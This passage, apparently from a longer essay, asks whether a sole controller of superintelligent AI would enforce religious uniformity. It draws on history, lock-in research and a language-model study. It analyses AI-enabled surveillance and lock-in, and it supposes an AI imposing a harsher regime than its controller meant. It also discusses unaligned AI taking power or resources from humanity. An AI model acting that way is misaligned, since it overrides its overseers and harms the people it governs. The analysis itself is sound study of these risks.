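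A ruler who is only mildly keen on uniformity is more worrying. In the Italian studies, people with strong binding values wanted a country only slightly stricter than their classmates did. That is reassuring while coercion is difficult, because a slight preference is not worth a civil war. It is much less reassuring once coercion takes almost no effort. On the other hand, a slight scruple could then be enough to stop her. If she dislikes frightening people, that is a reason for her not to coerce them, and AI does not weaken it unless it keeps the frightened people out of her sight.

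The rule also treats the value of conformity as fixed, but AI could change it too. In a debate on the website Cato Unbound (2019), Johnson and Koyama describe religion as an easy source of legitimacy for weak states. Stronger states can keep order through general laws, so they need religious unity less and can allow more freedom. Suppose the fairly keen ruler gets 45 of her 50 points from conformity because a shared faith keeps people obedient, and only 5 from conviction. If a superintelligent AI keeps order for her, she loses the 45 points, and the remaining 5 are less than the 10 she would lose by enforcing uniformity, so she goes on tolerating dissent. A ruler whose 50 points all come from conviction would keep them all and start enforcing.

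Hans Eicholz replied in the same debate that competition between states, rather than their strength, led them to seek the advantages of toleration. If he is right, a controller of the whole world would lack that incentive. Nobody could flee from her as Protestants could flee from Louis XIV to Prussia, and no rival would gain from her intolerance.

A controller's personal wishes would also matter more than a king's usually did. Koyama notes that Charles II of England favoured religious freedom but had little effect on the imprisonment of nonconforming Protestants or the execution of Catholics. A controller of superintelligent AI would be able to put their wishes into effect, whether tolerant or intolerant.

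### Surveillance and the people a ruler needs

Spying on a whole population used to take many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of about 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 to 70 inhabitants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could give authoritarian governments greater control by processing vast amounts of data to identify dissenters.

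Part of this may not require advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different kinds of government, examining each system across ten stages of its life cycle. Recurring features include heavy reliance on automation, the merging of large databases and gaps in oversight. These features do not closely match the type of government, and the systems need not be highly accurate or advanced. The study identifies what makes such practices possible but does not measure how much cheaper enforcement has become.

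An inaccurate detection system can frighten people into conforming, but it is a poor way to find the few who don't. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million worship in secret. A system that flags 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 secret worshippers and almost 50,000 other people. A human police force would have to investigate them all or punish them indiscriminately, and either would be expensive. A superintelligent AI might be able to investigate everyone flagged, or flag far fewer people by mistake.

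Superintelligent AI could strengthen a ruler more by replacing workers and soldiers than by watching them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that people who lose their economic leverage also lose political influence, and that the loss could be permanent if AI can also do the work they might otherwise move into. A general strike has little force when machines do the work, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can bring down a government only if it depends on them.

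Oil is a partial parallel, since a ruler with oil money depends less on taxing her people, though she still needs them to run ministries and serve in the army. Saudi Arabia restricts religion severely, but Norway also has a great deal of oil and is a liberal democracy. No ruler has ever governed without needing anyone, so the claim that such a ruler would be less tolerant is an extrapolation.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents may develop in unpredictable ways and undermine the regime, and the state cannot threaten them into confession or compliance as it can a human dissident. Automation would also leave many citizens redundant and disaffected.

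The possibility that AI will disobey is a good reason to doubt that anyone will become a single controller. It is little help in predicting what a controller would do, because by definition her AI obeys. Disaffected citizens would threaten a government that still relied on human police, but they would have much less power against one that didn't.

### Making a regime permanent

Mary I restored Catholicism in England in the 1550s and burned more than 200 Protestants. She died after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth re-established a Protestant national church. A ruler's death has ended many attempts at religious uniformity, or at least passed them to a successor with different views.

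Lock-in means fixing a set of values or institutions so firmly that they last for an extremely long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of intellectual work) would make lock-in feasible. The paper divides the problem into preserving information, executing intentions and preventing disruption. If Mary had commanded such an AI, it would have needed a lasting record of her wishes, a workforce that kept acting on that record, and protection from anyone or anything that might interrupt the work.

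Their list of what made past regimes unstable includes foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and technological or social changes that favour new values. A world government has no foreign rivals to intervene. An AI could keep applying a ruler's wishes after the ruler died, and if it supervised research and education, it could suppress changes likely to produce new values.

Human regimes also can't count on lasting loyalty, because officials change their minds and their children may not share their convictions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that AI supporters could be permanently loyal. A regime could save a copy of a model it trusted to be loyal and keep replacing its AI workers with fresh copies, so it would not need to win over each new generation of officials.

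A regime that lasts also preserves its moral mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a hypothetical in which developers trained advanced AI in the 1960s, with moral defects that many people at the time would not have recognised as defects. A controller who put tradition and authority first might be especially inclined to make her rules permanent, because she would tend to see change as decay. This is speculative, and a utopian certain of her plan for equality might do the same.

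*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* suggests that if advanced AI causes explosive technological progress, many new ways of making values persist could arrive quickly. A reader objected that the ability to modify oneself and design new beings leads to instability, because those who lock in their values will lose to those who can still change. That seems right as long as there is competition, but a single controller has no competitors unless her own AI systems diverge or she loses contact with distant settlements.

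Finnveden and colleagues consider whether stable institutions are feasible separately from how likely people are to build them and whether building them would be good. A controller could also use lock-in to protect freedom, for example by preventing any successor from banning a religion.

### What language models do with a moral profile

A controller would govern through her AI, which would have to work out policies from its information about her values. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, tested how moral values affect the political answers of twelve language models, from small open models to GPT-5.2. They gave each model a set of answers to moral questions that either endorsed or rejected a particular value. For the five moral foundations, the questions came from MFQ-1. The model then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an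 online quiz that scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian, each on a scale from −10 to 10.

The table shows how much more authoritarian the models scored, on average, when they endorsed a value than when they rejected it. In one version of the test, the models answered for themselves. In another, they acted as political strategists and chose the answers most likely to appeal to a voter with that moral profile.

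| Value | Answering for itself | Appealing to a voter |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| Loyalty | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Purity | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Care | −3.7 | −5.3 |
| Fairness | −3.9 | −5.6 |

These are large shifts on a 20-point axis. When the models answered for themselves, endorsing authority moved eleven of the twelve toward the authoritarian end, and half of them crossed the midpoint. The binding values moved economic answers less, by 0.6 to 2.9 points to the right.

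The shifts are large partly because the method compares a model that accepts everything about a value with one that rejects everything about it, and hardly anyone does either. A comparison with the models' ordinary answers would probably give smaller figures. The Political Compass Test also includes questions about religion and personal values, so it overlaps with the moral questionnaire, as measures of authoritarianism do.

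Yuan and colleagues also tested 100 people and found that their answers shifted in the same directions as the models' answers. But that comparison covered only utilitarianism (judging acts by their overall consequences) and deontology (judging acts by duties and rules), so it does not show that the models were right about people who value loyalty, authority or purity.

The experiment is even weaker evidence of how a ruler's AI would behave. The models chose answers on a quiz and had no power over anyone. Nobody asked them whether a rule should cover outsiders or how severely to punish people who broke it. A superintelligent AI might also know its controller well enough that it wouldn't need to infer her politics from a moral profile.

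The voter version still gives reason for concern because Yuan and colleagues say it may exaggerate the link between moral and political positions, much as people do when they imagine a typical conservative. If a controller told her AI that she cared about authority and left the details to it, the AI might impose a harsher regime than she intended. She could correct it if it asked her first, or if she ever looked at the results.

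### Whether reflection would soften a controller

A superintelligent AI could also help its controller think by explaining what life is like for the people she disapproves of and pointing out where her principles conflict. AI alignment researchers debated in 2021 whether most people would want this kind of help.

A sceptic in that debate thought many researchers wrongly assume that everyone, like them, suspects their own moral views are confused and wants to reason their way to better values. The sceptic thought this was true of moral philosophers and few others. On this view, most people display virtue to earn standing in their group, and experience the group's rules as plain facts about right and wrong. When such a person asks an AI to make her more moral, she may partly want fewer doubts about what she already believes.

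A superintelligent AI might persuade its controller to drop rules that rest on factual mistakes. Justinian thought that blasphemy caused earthquakes, and a patient AI that understood seismology might have changed his mind. Rules that rest on disgust or a sense of the sacred may be harder to change. If moral intuitions come first and reasons afterwards, as Haidt and Joseph hold, an AI could supply endless excellent reasons for whatever its controller already felt. She could also tell it to stop arguing. If disagreement itself makes her feel threatened, reflection might make her stricter.

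The main reply to the sceptic was that philosophers seek status too, in a group that happens to reward doubt. The reply also held that people's underlying values are fairly fixed and, for most people, include some concern for others, so the future might be tolerable even if nobody's morals improved. An AI could build each person a separate society, as isolated as they liked, and people who agreed could share one. The person who replied admitted that some of these societies would be unpleasant but thought the arrangement far better than extinction.

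The proposal included a way to deal with people who want to control each other's lives. The AI would run two rounds of bargaining on everyone's behalf. In the first, it would treat each person's wishes about other people's lives as already satisfied, so a wish to stop strangers having gay sex, for example, would carry no weight. The second round would start from that result and let people bargain over all their wishes. Alice could then give up something in her society that she hardly cared about but Bob found unbearable, in exchange for Bob doing the same for her.

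A sceptic asked what would stop people from creating copies of their enemies to punish, or a population of underlings to dominate. The answer was that the AI would forbid copying existing people without their consent, but would allow people to create underlings. Separate societies would give more protection to the people who took part in the bargaining than to anyone created or born later.

A controller with member scope could easily accept separate societies, since she has no wish to govern outsiders. For a controller with universal scope, separate societies would defeat the purpose of enforcing her values. If she thinks blasphemy is wrong everywhere, she would object to it in a walled society too. The bargaining scheme would ignore that objection in the first round, but she commands the AI, so nobody could force her to take part. She might allow separate societies within limits, letting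 people choose their food and music but not their religion.

A contender for sole control would have more reason to agree to tolerance before she had won. Several contenders who each feared living under one of the others might all prefer separate societies to that risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. If so, rivals might be able to bind themselves to tolerance while none of them was sure of victory, though a contender who was certain that God would give her victory would have no reason to sign.

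### Enforced uniformity compared with an unaligned AI

Most people would choose a free and varied future over rule by either a controller who enforces uniformity or an unaligned AI. Choosing between those two rulers is harder, partly because rule by either could turn out in many ways.

A human controller has a clear advantage over an unaligned AI on survival, because even a harsh regime might leave nearly everyone alive. The main qualification is that if AI makes her subjects dispensable, she loses less by killing those who refuse to conform. In the best case, an unaligned AI would care slightly about people, and that would be enough for it to spare them because it would give up so little by doing so. An AI with no concern for people would have no reason to leave us the planet.

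If people survived, they could be freer under an unaligned AI than under a devout human controller. The AI might take nearly all the resources in the universe and leave humanity a small share to use as we pleased. But an unaligned AI could also enforce the most extreme uniformity imaginable. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes the AI catastrophe that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky fears as one in which all boundaries collapse and "everywhere, a single pattern prevails". The stock example is a universe full of paperclips.

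The case for the controller is strongest if uniformity covers only a few things. People who have to attend a weekly service and keep quiet about their doubts can still fall in love, make jokes and raise children. But the loss of freedom is real, and far worse for some than for others. A gay man or an apostate might lose nearly everything that mattered to him under rules his neighbours barely noticed.

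Extinction is irreversible, whereas a controller might mellow, die without an heir or decide to give up power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why attempts to correct it would fail. Lock-in could explain this, but only if the controller wants it and the technology works. With an unaligned AI, the best case for humans is that it takes power before it is capable enough to keep it. If it is capable enough, surviving humans would have no more hope of removing it than of removing a human controller with the same technology, and they could not appeal to its conscience.

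Enforced uniformity and unaligned AI are hardest to compare over the long run. Under enforced uniformity, people could live mostly contented lives for billions of years without ever trying other ways of living or discovering what is wrong with their own. An unaligned AI might leave nothing of value, or it might create minds that enjoy their existence and keep developing in ways no controller would permit. Anyone who thinks such minds matter would value that second outcome highly.

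A future under a single controller could also be worse than an empty universe. In an example with invented values, an empty universe is worth 0, a contented but uniform civilisation is worth 40, and a civilisation whose ruler keeps heretics alive to punish them is worth −100. If the unaligned AI would leave the universe empty, the controller has the higher expected value as long as the chance of the punishing regime is below about 29 per cent. If that regime is worth −1,000, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent. People who agree about how likely such a ruler is could still disagree about which future to prefer, because they disagree about how much suffering would outweigh everyone else's contentment.
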